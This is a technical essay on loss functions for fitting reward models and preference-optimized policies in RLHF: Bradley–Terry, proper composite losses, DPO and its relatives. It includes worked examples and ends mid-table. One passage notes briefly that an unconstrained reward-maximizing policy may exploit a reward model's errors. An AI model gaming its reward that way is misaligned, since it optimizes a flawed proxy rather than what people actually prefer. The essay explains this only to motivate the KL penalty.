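# Proper composite and order-preserving losses in reward modeling

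## Reward models, preference probabilities and KL-regularized policies

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, as a measure of how good the response is. Developers fit it to pairwise comparisons, in which a labeler, usually a person but sometimes another model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then train the language model to give responses that earn high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

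Fitting a reward model means minimizing a loss, which assigns a penalty to each comparison based on the rewards of its two responses. Several losses are in use, and they differ in what one can learn from the fitted rewards. If the loss is proper composite, one can use the minimizer to compute how often labelers prefer one response to the other. The minimizer of a loss that is only order-preserving ranks the responses correctly, but the sizes of the gaps between their rewards may be meaningless.

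Much of the present set-up comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a paper on training agents in Atari games and similar tasks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behavior and marked which they preferred. They could also mark the two as equally good or as impossible to compare, and pairs they could not compare were left out of the data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. In the recipe that became standard, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then fit the reward model, then run reinforcement learning against it. The reward model is a language model, usually a copy of the instruction-tuned one, with a small linear layer on top that outputs the score.

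### What a comparison measures

Labelers disagree with each other, so it helps to think of a comparison as the toss of a biased coin. The preference probability is the bias of that coin: the chance that a labeler, shown two responses to a prompt, picks the first. The notation is $p(y_1 \succ y_2)$. (Everything below happens within a single prompt, so the formulas leave the prompt out.)

Getting from these probabilities to rewards takes an assumption about the labelers. The usual one is that every response has a true reward $r^*(y)$ and that

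$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = F\big(r^*(y_1) - r^*(y_2)\big)$$

for some increasing function $F$, the choice link. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the choice link is the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The model has an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Each item has a positive strength $s$, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$. Set $s = e^{r}$, divide top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$, and the logistic function of $r_1 - r_2$ comes out. Chess players will recognize the idea from Elo ratings, where a difference in points gives an estimate of the chance of winning, and the 2017 paper draws exactly that comparison.

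Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right. But it gives each response a single reward, so it cannot represent, for example, cycles in which labelers mostly prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

For concreteness, take one prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 3, 1 and 0. Labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and all three pairs come up equally often. The strengths are $e^3 \approx 20.1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, so:

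- a beats b with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$
- b beats c with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$
- a beats c with probability $\sigma(3) = 0.953$

Even the worst response beats the best one about once in 21 comparisons.

A developer sees only the wins and losses, and has to work back to the rewards. The standard way is maximum likelihood: choose the reward function $r$ under which the recorded choices were most probable. If $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ the loser, the model gives that outcome probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$. Taking the logarithm turns the product over comparisons into a sum, and flipping the sign turns maximizing into minimizing. Each comparison then contributes

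$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{-(r(y_w) - r(y_l))}\big),$$

which is the logistic loss. So the logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model, and anyone who minimizes it is fitting that model. At the true rewards of the example, a comparison in which a beats c costs 0.049, and the rare one in which c beats a costs 3.049.

### Margin losses and their minimizers

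The logistic loss depends only on the winner's score minus the loser's. Any loss with this property is a margin loss, and there are plenty of others. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the whole family as $f(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ and fill in $f$ from the older literature on classification. With $z$ for the score difference, the hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-z)$, the squared loss is $(z-1)^2$ and the exponential loss is $e^{-z}$. (The term has a second use. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted an extra number from the score difference when raters felt strongly about a choice, and Lambert uses "margin loss" for that variant. Meta dropped the extra term in Llama 3.)

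The link to classification is quite literal. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, treat a pair of responses as the input and the labeler's choice as a label $t$, equal to $+1$ if the first response wins and $-1$ if the second does. The risk of a reward function is then its expected loss,

$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(t \cdot (r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big)\big],$$

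where the average runs over both the pairs and the labelers' choices. The average loss on a dataset is an estimate of the risk. Talking about the risk directly means pretending to have unlimited data, which is a helpful pretense, because any fault that remains belongs to the loss and not to a shortage of comparisons.

Now take one pair alone, with preference probability $p$, and let the score difference $d$ be any number at all. Its share of the risk is

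$$p\,\ell(d) + (1-p)\,\ell(-d).$$

The pointwise minimizer is the value of $d$ that minimizes the expected loss for a given $p$. For the logistic loss, the derivative of the expected loss is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero at $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The probability that a is preferred to b is 0.881, so the minimizer is $d \approx 2$, which matches the true reward gap.

A reward model assigns one score to each response, so it can't have a separate $d$ for each pair. The gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. The joint minimizer is the reward function that minimizes the risk over all pairs at once. In the example with the logistic loss, the pointwise minimizers are 2, 1 and 3. Since 2 + 1 = 3, they satisfy the constraint, and one reward function attains all of them.

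The squared loss behaves differently on the same labels. Its pointwise minimizer is $2p - 1$, which gives 0.762 for a against b, 0.462 for b against c and 0.905 for a against c. The first two add up to 1.224 rather than 0.905, so no reward function can match all three. The joint minimizer is a compromise with gaps of 0.655, 0.356 and 1.011. Tang and colleagues show that, up to a constant, it gives each response a reward equal to its average chance of beating a response drawn at random from the data. With the loss in the form $(z-1)^2$, this average is also multiplied by 2, and a response compared with itself counts as winning half the time. The average is a sensible quantity and puts a, b and c in the right order, but it isn't the true reward. Tang and colleagues also warn that such formulas for the joint minimizer exist only in a few special cases, so for most losses the pointwise minimizer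 has a formula but the joint one has to be found numerically.

### The KL-regularized policy

A policy $\pi$ assigns each response the probability $\pi(y)$ that the language model produces it. A policy that maximized only reward would always give the top-scoring response. Practitioners avoid this because the learned reward is only an estimate, and such a policy may exploit the reward model's errors (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) adds that the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and that an unconstrained policy collapses onto a few high-reward answers.

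So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the instruction-tuned model that training starts from:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one puts more probability on responses that the reference rarely gives. The KL coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used this penalty in 2019, with $\beta$ either constant or adjusted during training to reach a target divergence. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

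This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one expectation, so that the objective becomes $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\big]$. Then define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substitute that into the objective, and the reference policy cancels:

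$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the KL-regularized policy. To compute it, we multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalize. The reward enters only through $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient. Because the reward is in an exponent, the policy is sensitive to the size of the gaps between rewards.

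In the running example, the reference policy generates responses a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the best response, a, is the least likely. The KL coefficient is 1.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.1 | 2.009 | 0.587 |
| b | 1 | 0.3 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.175 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 3.424$. Expected reward rises from 0.60 under the reference policy to 2.00 under the optimal one. Subtracting the KL divergence of 0.77 gives an objective of 1.23, which equals $\log Z$, as the identity above requires. A lower coefficient would move the policy further from the reference. At $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of $a$ is 0.935.

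Nobody can fill in such a table for a real language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response and estimating it takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, in which they sample responses, score them and adjust the model. The closed form is still the right basis for analysis, since it gives the policy that training is meant to reach.

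### Direct preference optimization

It also has a practical use. The expression for the reward that appeared in the derivation,

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z,$$

contains the troublesome $Z$ only as a constant, the same for every response to the prompt. A margin loss depends on differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. Rafailov and colleagues saw that one could therefore skip the separate reward model. They put the log-ratio $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ of the policy under training in the place of the reward and minimized the logistic loss directly over policies:

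$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. In the example, the log-ratios of the optimal policy are 1.769 for a, −0.231 for b and −1.231 for c. They all differ from the true rewards by the same 1.231, so the gaps between them match the true reward gaps of 2 and 1, which confirms the algebra.

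Tang and colleagues show that the substitution works for any margin loss, not just the logistic loss. The policy that minimizes the substituted loss is the KL-regularized policy for the reward function that minimizes the original loss. Two well-known relatives of DPO are examples: SLiC, which uses the hinge loss, and IPO, which uses the squared loss. A loss's effect on the reward function therefore carries over to the policy, even when there is no separate reward model.

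That equivalence applies to exact minimizers, which training may not reach. Lambert describes a known weakness of DPO in which the probabilities of the winning and losing responses both fall, but the losing response's falls more, so the margin grows and the loss decreases. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that appear in no comparison.

### Same order, different policy

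Suppose that one reward model gives a, b and c the rewards 3, 1 and 0, and another gives them 2, 1.9 and 0. Both rank the responses correctly, so both would get a perfect score on a test that counts correctly ordered pairs. But with the same reference policy and the same $\beta$, the second model leads to a policy that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.221, 0.600 and 0.179. The second-best response gets most of the probability, and the expected true reward is 1.26, compared with 2.00 under the first model's policy. Changing $\beta$ can't turn the second policy into the first, because it scales both gaps between rewards by the same factor, and the ratio of those gaps differs between the two models.

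Judging by the arithmetic, the choice of loss can matter a good deal, but the practical evidence for this is weaker. On a summarization task, Tang and colleagues found that their different losses performed about equally well once they had tuned $\beta$ for each, and Lambert judges the choice among DPO-like algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data. Both conclusions concern whole training runs, where limited data and incomplete optimization probably hide some of the difference between the losses' minimizers. A narrower question is whether a loss could separate 3, 1, 0 from 2, 1.9, 0 even with unlimited comparisons. We can answer it by hand, starting from the pointwise minimizer.

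## Checking whether a loss recovers preference probabilities

We can compute a preference probability from the pointwise minimizer only if different probabilities give different scores. The logistic loss meets this condition because we can invert its minimizer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Checking other losses is easier if we start with an older, simpler problem, in which the model predicts the probability itself.

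### Proper losses

Suppose a model predicts that the first of two responses wins with probability $q$. The penalty is $\ell_1(q)$ if that response wins and $\ell_0(q)$ if it loses. When the true preference probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$L(p,q) = p\,\ell_1(q) + (1-p)\,\ell_0(q).$$

The loss is proper if $q=p$ minimizes this expression for every $p$, and strictly proper if $q=p$ is the only minimizer. The statistician Leonard Savage developed much of the theory in 1971 with human forecasters in mind. A forecaster scored with a proper loss can't lower their expected loss by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

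The most obvious penalty, $1-q$ if the first response wins and $q$ if it loses, fails this test. In the running example, a beats b with probability 0.881. Predicting $q = 0.881$ gives an average penalty of 0.210, while predicting $q = 1$ gives only 0.119, so exaggerating lowers the penalty. With the log loss, $-\log q$ if the first response wins and $-\log(1-q)$ if it loses, the average rises from 0.365 at $q = 0.881$ to 0.558 at $q = 0.99$.

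For a differentiable loss there is a quick check. If $q=p$ is to be the minimizer, the derivative of the expected penalty must vanish there:

$$p\,\ell_1'(p) + (1-p)\,\ell_0'(p) = 0.$$

Reid and Williamson (2009) state in *Composite Binary Losses* that the loss is proper exactly when $\ell_0$ never decreases and the equation holds for every $p$. Once we choose $\ell_0$, the equation therefore determines $\ell_1$ up to a constant.

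Savage's own characterization is easier to draw. Let $H(p)$ be the lowest expected penalty anyone can achieve when the true probability is $p$. For a fixed prediction $q$, the expected penalty is a straight line in $p$. A loss is proper when $H$ is concave and the line for each $q$ touches the curve at $p=q$:

$$L(p,q) = H(q) + (p-q)\,H'(q).$$

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) gives a short proof that a proper loss is strictly proper exactly when $H$ is strictly concave, meaning that its graph has no straight segments. For the log loss, $H$ is the binary entropy, which is strictly concave. The zero–one loss is 1 when the prediction falls on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise. Its $H(p) = \min(p, 1-p)$ consists of two straight segments, so the loss is proper but not strictly proper. When $p = 0.881$, for example, a prediction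 of 0.6 has the same expected loss as a prediction of 0.881, so the zero–one loss is no use for estimating probabilities.

The vertical distance between the line and the curve is the extra expected loss from predicting $q$ when the true probability is $p$. For the log loss, this distance is the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with parameters $p$ and $q$. For the squared loss, which is $(1-q)^2$ or $q^2$ depending on which response is preferred, it is $(p-q)^2$. When no reward function fits every pair, these distances determine how the reward function that minimizes the loss trades off errors across pairs.

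### The loss link

A reward model outputs scores, so we need a function to convert score differences into probabilities. A composite loss does this in two steps: an increasing function $G$ turns the score difference $v$ into a probability $G(v)$, and a loss for probabilities then supplies the penalty. If that inner loss is proper, the whole is a proper composite loss, and $G$ is its loss link. (Reid and Williamson use "link" for the inverse function, from probabilities to scores.)

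In practice we start from the other end. Someone proposes a margin loss $\varphi$, with no mention of $G$ or of an inner loss, and we want to know whether they exist. Setting the derivative of a pair's expected loss, $p\,\varphi(v) + (1-p)\,\varphi(-v)$, to zero gives

$$p\,\varphi'(v) = (1-p)\,\varphi'(-v).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the test:

$$p = G(v) = \frac{\varphi'(-v)}{\varphi'(v)+\varphi'(-v)}.$$

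This is the loss link, if there is one. Reid and Williamson prove that using any other link to convert the scores of a differentiable margin loss to probabilities gives inconsistent probability estimates.

A zero derivative doesn't guarantee a minimum, so we also need to check the derivative's sign on either side of the zero. The derivative of the expected loss is $(\varphi'(v)+\varphi'(-v))\,(p - G(v))$. If the first factor is negative and $G$ is strictly increasing, the expected loss falls until $G(v)$ reaches $p$ and rises afterwards, so the minimizer is unique. If $G$ is flat on an interval, all scores in that interval have the same expected loss when $p$ equals the value of $G$ there.

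The exponential loss, for example, has derivative $-e^{-v}$, so the test gives $e^{v}/(e^{v}+e^{-v}) = \sigma(2v)$. The table gives the results for five losses, with the minimizing scores for the three preference probabilities in the running example.

| Loss | $\varphi(v)$ | Result of the test | Score at 0.731 | Score at 0.881 | Score at 0.953 | Strictly proper composite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
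| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-v})$ | $\sigma(v)$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Exponential | $e^{-v}$ | $\sigma(2v)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| Squared | $(v-1)^2$ | $(1+v)/2$ | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.905 | yes, for scores from −1 to 1 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-v)$ | 1/2 between −1 and 1, then 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{v})$ | 1/2 everywhere | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | no |

For the squared loss, the formula makes sense only if the model keeps its scores between −1 and 1, and an ordinary reward model has no such limit. A score of 1.2, for example, would correspond to a probability of 1.1. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2020) gives an example where clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't fix the problem. Three data points have true probabilities 0, 1/3 and 1, and the model is a straight line. With the squared loss, the best line gives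 the middle point a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.33, because the loss also penalizes the line for overshooting at the ends. The squared hinge loss, $\max(0,1-v)^2$, has the same link with the clipping built in. It doesn't penalize overshooting, and it recovers all three probabilities.

The hinge loss gives a score of 1 to every probability strictly between one half and 1. From that score one can tell which response labelers prefer, but not whether 73% or 95% of them prefer it. Reid and Williamson explain the failure with a smooth approximation, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha(1-v)})$, which approaches the hinge loss as $\alpha$ grows. For any finite $\alpha$ this is a strictly proper composite loss. The three probabilities lead to scores of 1.05, 1.19 and 1.29 at $\alpha = 10$, and 1.005, 1.019 and 1.029 at $\alpha = 100$. In principle one could still recover the probabilities from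 these scores, but a small error in a trained model's score would hide the differences between them. A loss that passes the test can therefore still be close to useless in practice, so it's worth checking how steep the link is as well as whether it exists.

The sigmoid loss belongs to a family in which $\varphi(v)+\varphi(-v)$ is a constant $K$. These are the symmetric losses. Differentiating the condition gives $\varphi'(v) = \varphi'(-v)$, so the test returns 1/2 at every score where the derivative isn't zero. That doesn't mean that the loss estimates every probability as one half. It means that the formula contains no information about $p$, and the expected loss shows why:

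$$p\,\varphi(v) + (1-p)\,(K-\varphi(v)) = (1-p)K + (2p-1)\,\varphi(v).$$

The preference probability $p$ affects only an additive constant and the multiplier of $\varphi(v)$. For any $p$ above one half, the multiplier is positive, so the best score is the one that minimizes $\varphi$. For the sigmoid loss, that score is infinite.

This is also why Nishimori and colleagues recommend symmetric losses for data with many wrong labels. Flipping a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, with $\varepsilon$ below one half, scales the multiplier by $1-2\varepsilon$ but keeps its sign, so the minimizer doesn't change. Reid and Williamson show that no convex proper loss is robust in this way. That seems partly unavoidable, since flipping labels changes the probabilities that a proper loss is meant to estimate.

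Reid and Williamson also prove that a loss is strictly proper exactly when minimizing it puts the prediction on the correct side of every threshold, 0.9 as well as 0.5. Classification calibration is weaker because it only requires the minimizer to identify the more often preferred response, which means putting the prediction on the correct side of 0.5. The hinge and symmetric losses guarantee only this weaker property. What that implies for the order of responses is a separate question.

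### One reward function for all pairs

The test checks each pair separately, but a reward model's score differences must also add up across pairs. This imposes a condition that does not arise in classification.

Suppose labelers follow the choice link $F$, so that a pair with true reward gap $x$ has preference probability $F(x)$. The pointwise minimizer is then the score $h(x)$ for which $G(h(x)) = F(x)$. Now take three responses, with a gap of $x$ between the first and second and $y$ between the second and third. The pointwise minimizers are $h(x)$, $h(y)$ and, for the outer pair, $h(x+y)$. One reward function can attain all three only if

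$$h(x) + h(y) = h(x+y).$$

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all $x$ and $y$ are $h(x) = cx$ with $c$ positive. The condition for a reward model is therefore

$$F(x) = G(cx).$$

The loss link must match the choice link up to scale. The reward function $c\,r^*$ then attains every pointwise minimizer, so it minimizes the risk.

Mey and Loog prove that, under mild regularity conditions, minimizing a strictly proper composite loss recovers the true probabilities if and only if the model class can represent them. In ordinary classification, a bigger network can usually meet that requirement, but it doesn't help here because the scores are still differences between rewards, however flexible the reward function is.

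On Bradley–Terry data, the logistic loss matches with $c=1$ and recovers the reward gaps of 2 and 1. The exponential loss matches with $c = 1/2$, since $\sigma(2 \cdot x/2) = \sigma(x)$, and gives gaps of 1 and 0.5. Every gap is half its true size. A developer who knows about this scale error can double the rewards, or halve the KL coefficient, and get exactly the right policy.

The squared loss doesn't match, so its fit in the running example was a compromise. Its joint gaps of 0.655 and 0.356 convert to probabilities of 0.828 and 0.678, but the true values are 0.881 and 0.731. The outer gap of 1.011 converts to 1.006, which is impossible for a probability. All three are off by 0.053 because minimizing the squared error in the probabilities spreads the error evenly here.

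Nishimori and colleagues list the squared and logistic losses among those that allow exact recovery of the reward. For a single pair, this is true of the squared loss. A score of 0.762 converts to a probability of 0.881, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a reward gap of 2. But they also require the scores to be differences of one reward function, and under that requirement the squared loss fails to recover the reward exactly once labelers compare three items a, b and c with each other.

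The distortion in this example is mild. The ratio of the two fitted gaps is 1.84 instead of 2, so multiplying the fitted rewards by about 3 would correct most of the error. The distortion grows with the size of the gaps because the squared loss works with probabilities, which flatten out near 1. If a's true reward were 6 instead of 3, the true gaps would be 5 and 1, but the squared loss would give 0.835 and 0.311. The ratio would then be 2.7 instead of 5. Rescaling could not correct this shape error, in which the ratios between gaps are wrong as well as their overall size.

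The mismatch does no harm on the training data when labelers compare a with b and b with c but never a with c. No constraint then links the two scores, so the squared loss attains both pointwise minimizers. Many datasets are even sparser. The binarized version of UltraFeedback, which Nishimori and colleagues use in their experiments, has just one pair of responses for each prompt. With such data, a developer could convert each fitted score to a probability and then to a reward gap. But the KL-regularized policy needs rewards for all the responses it might produce, so it relies on the reward model's generalization, which the theorem does not cover.

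None of this makes the squared loss worse than the logistic in general. If labelers followed a linear choice link, $F(x) = (1+x)/2$, the squared loss would match and the logistic would not. Reward gaps of 0.5 and 0.3 would give preference probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and, for the outer pair, 0.90. The logistic loss turns these into scores of 1.10, 0.62 and 2.20, and the first two add up to only 1.72. Experiments in *Sign-SZPO* (2025) suggest that the problem can be serious: most of the methods that assumed a logistic choice link did much worse when the true link was linear. (Some methods can do without knowing the choice link, at a price.)

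Recovering the preference probabilities therefore depends on whether the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine the logistic loss without assuming that they do. They show that, apart from a constant, its risk is proportional to the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and those the reward model implies, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model, the divergence can reach zero for every pair, and minimizing the loss recovers the probabilities exactly. If they don't, minimizing the loss gives the closest Bradley–Terry model by this weighted average, so the result depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare most often.

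A developer can check for such a misfit directly, because under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, add up along any chain of responses. In the running example, 2 and 1 add up to 3. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four responses for which the log-odds don't add up. Labelers are almost indifferent between the first and second, with log-odds of −0.04, and strongly prefer the second to the fourth, with log-odds of 3.89. The sum is 3.86, but the log-odds of the first against the fourth are −1.94. The preferences among the four responses contain a cycle, so no reward function could represent them, whatever the choice link. Minimizing the logistic loss still produces a reward function, and the developer couldn't detect the problem from the fitted scores alone.

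### *DPO Unchained* and the choice of link

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, appear to do away with the matching condition. They extend DPO to a broad class of choice models, including ones in which a labeler may decline to choose. Their main result, Theorem 4.3, concerns any strictly increasing function $\psi$ and any strictly increasing function $\tilde F$ with values between 0 and 1. It states that some strictly proper loss $(\ell_0, \ell_1)$ satisfies

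$$\psi(z) = \ell_0(\tilde F(z)).$$

If labelers always choose, $\tilde F$ can be the choice link $F$. The training loss for a winner that leads by $z$ is $\psi(-z)$, so $\psi(z) = e^{z}$ gives the exponential loss. Zhou and colleagues conclude that any such training loss works with any choice model in their class, and that developers can ignore the choice model.

The theorem is correct. If we define $\ell_0(q) = \psi(F^{-1}(q))$, then $\ell_0$ is increasing, and the equation relating the two partial losses of a proper loss gives a matching $\ell_1$. The problem is in what happens to $\ell_1$ afterwards.

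The exponential loss with a logistic choice link makes a good test. Zhou and colleagues don't work out this case, but the construction in their appendix applies to it directly. Since $F^{-1}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the first half is

$$\ell_0(q) = e^{\log\frac{q}{1-q}} = \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The appendix gives the second half through its derivative, $\ell_1'(q) = -\frac{1-q}{q}\,\ell_0'(q)$. Here $\ell_0'(q) = 1/(1-q)^2$, so $\ell_1'(q) = -\frac{1}{q(1-q)}$, and integrating gives

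$$\ell_1(q) = -\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

up to a constant. The pair is indeed strictly proper. In terms of the score difference $v$, with $q = \sigma(v)$, the penalty is $-v$ if the first response wins and $e^{v}$ if it loses. For a against b the expected penalty is $-0.881\,v + 0.119\,e^{v}$, which is smallest at $v=2$, the true gap.

DPO-style training minimizes a different loss. The data list the winner first in every comparison, and the training loss applies $\psi$ to all of them and never uses $\ell_1$. Whichever response wins, the penalty is $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the winner's lead. For a against b, the expected penalty is $0.881\,e^{-v} + 0.119\,e^{v}$, which is smallest at $v=1$. The loss link is still $\sigma(2v)$, as in the table. A developer who used the logistic choice link, $\sigma(1)$, would conclude that a beats b 73% of the time, when the true figure is 88%.

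The theorem therefore guarantees that a proper loss exists with $\psi$ as one of its two partial losses, but not that training on $\psi$ alone recovers the chosen model's probabilities. That also requires the partial losses to be mirror images, $\ell_1(q) = \ell_0(1-q)$ up to a constant, in which case the link is again the one given by Reid and Williamson's formula. DPO meets this requirement.

A developer who wants to use the full pair can enter each comparison twice, once with the winner first and once with the loser first. The two penalties add up to $e^{-z} - z$. This is again a margin loss, and the test confirms that its link is $\sigma(v)$, so it recovers the Bradley–Terry reward without rescaling. Its obvious drawback is that the term $-z$ has no lower bound and a constant slope. With one label per pair, which is common, nothing in the loss would stop training from pushing the two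 scores ever further apart. The logistic loss also pushes the scores apart on such data, but its slope shrinks toward zero as the gap grows.

The same problem affects SimPO, a popular modification of DPO that subtracts a fixed number $\gamma$ from the winner's lead before applying the logistic loss. Zhou and colleagues justify $\gamma$ as a home advantage, as in statistical models of sports results. But a home advantage belongs to one side before anyone knows the result, while $\gamma$ always counts against the winner. With $\gamma = 1$, the test gives minimizing scores of 1.65, 2.88 and 3.96 for true gaps of 1, 2 and 3. The loss is still strictly proper composite, so each score alone determines a probability. But 1.65 and 2.88 add up to 4.53, well above 3.96, so subtracting $\gamma$ stops the loss from matching the Bradley–Terry model.

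Zhou and colleagues also tested their own non-convex loss, which their theorem covers, in a small experiment. For a positive parameter $a$, the loss equals $e^{-z}$ when $z \geq \log(2/a)$ and $a - \frac{a^2}{4}e^{z}$ for smaller $z$. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with it and had another language model compare the results with those of the exponential loss. The new loss won 44.6% of comparisons at $a=10$, 54.5% at $a=6$ and 53.0% at $a=3$, averaged over two runs.

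For this loss, the test gives a link of $\sigma(2v)$ for scores up to $\log(a/2)$ and a constant $a^2/(a^2+4)$ above that. This ceiling is 0.96 for $a=10$, 0.90 for $a=6$ and 0.69 for $a=3$. The minimizing score goes to infinity for any preference stronger than the ceiling, so at $a=3$ the loss would treat all three pairs in the running example alike. The two versions with the lower ceilings still had the better win rates. Two runs of a small model are weak evidence, but they fit Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that quite different losses can perform about equally well in practice.

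## Checking whether a loss preserves the order of responses

A loss that fails the test for preference probabilities may still order responses correctly. That is sometimes all a developer needs, for instance when picking the best of several sampled responses. The hinge and symmetric losses guarantee the right sign for each pair taken alone, but this guarantee may not hold when one reward function is fitted to all pairs.

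The guarantee for single pairs is classification calibration, which Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe defined in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006). Write $C_p(v) = p\,\varphi(v) + (1-p)\,\varphi(-v)$ for the expected loss of a pair with preference probability $p$ and score difference $v$. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every $p$ other than one half, scores that are zero or have the wrong sign can't bring the expected loss down to its lowest value:

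$$\inf_{v(2p-1)\le 0} C_p(v) \;>\; \inf_{v} C_p(v).$$

The infimum is the lowest value a quantity reaches or approaches. For the hinge loss at $p = 0.881$, the lowest expected loss is 0.238, at a score of 1. Among scores that aren't positive, the lowest expected loss is 1, at a score of 0, so the condition holds.

Calibration is easier to check for convex losses, which are calibrated exactly when they are differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The slope of $C_p$ at zero is $(2p-1)\,\varphi'(0)$, so if $\varphi'(0)$ is negative, the expected loss falls as the score moves from zero toward the preferred response. Tang and colleagues require every loss in their family to have a negative slope at zero.

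### From single pairs to a ranking

Nishimori and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that if a loss is classification-calibrated, the reward function that minimizes its risk ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. They assume that labelers choose the better response more than half the time and that every pair has a positive chance of appearing in the data. The theorem would show that nearly every loss in use preserves the order of responses, and they rely on it to argue that a classification-calibrated loss also improves the policy.

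Their proof goes through the zero–one risk, which is the share of comparisons in which the reward model names the loser. Its excess over the lowest possible value is

$$\sum_{\text{misordered pairs}} w(y_1,y_2)\,\big|2p(y_1 \succ y_2)-1\big|,$$

where $w$ is how often the pair appears. By a theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, driving the risk of a calibrated loss to its infimum also drives the zero–one risk to its infimum. The sum above must then go to zero. There are finitely many pairs and each has positive weight, so no misordered pair can remain.

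The proof fails at the second step. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem is about functions that can give each pair any score, so its infimum is the average of the pointwise minima. A reward model can only produce differences between rewards, so its lowest risk may be higher. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove that it is strictly higher for the hinge, squared, squared hinge and absolute losses. For these losses, minimizing the risk over reward functions never reaches the infimum that the theorem requires, so the theorem does not apply to the result.

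### The hinge loss ties two unequal responses

The conclusion itself can also fail, not only its proof. If a, b and c instead have true rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, with Bradley–Terry labels and equal sampling as before, then a beats b 59.9% of the time, b beats c 62.2% of the time and a beats c 71.1% of the time. The pointwise minimizer of the hinge loss is 1 for all three pairs, but no reward function can give all three pairs a difference of 1. The table gives the expected hinge loss for three candidate reward functions.

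| Scores of a, b, c | a against b | b against c | a against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.578 | 0.778 |
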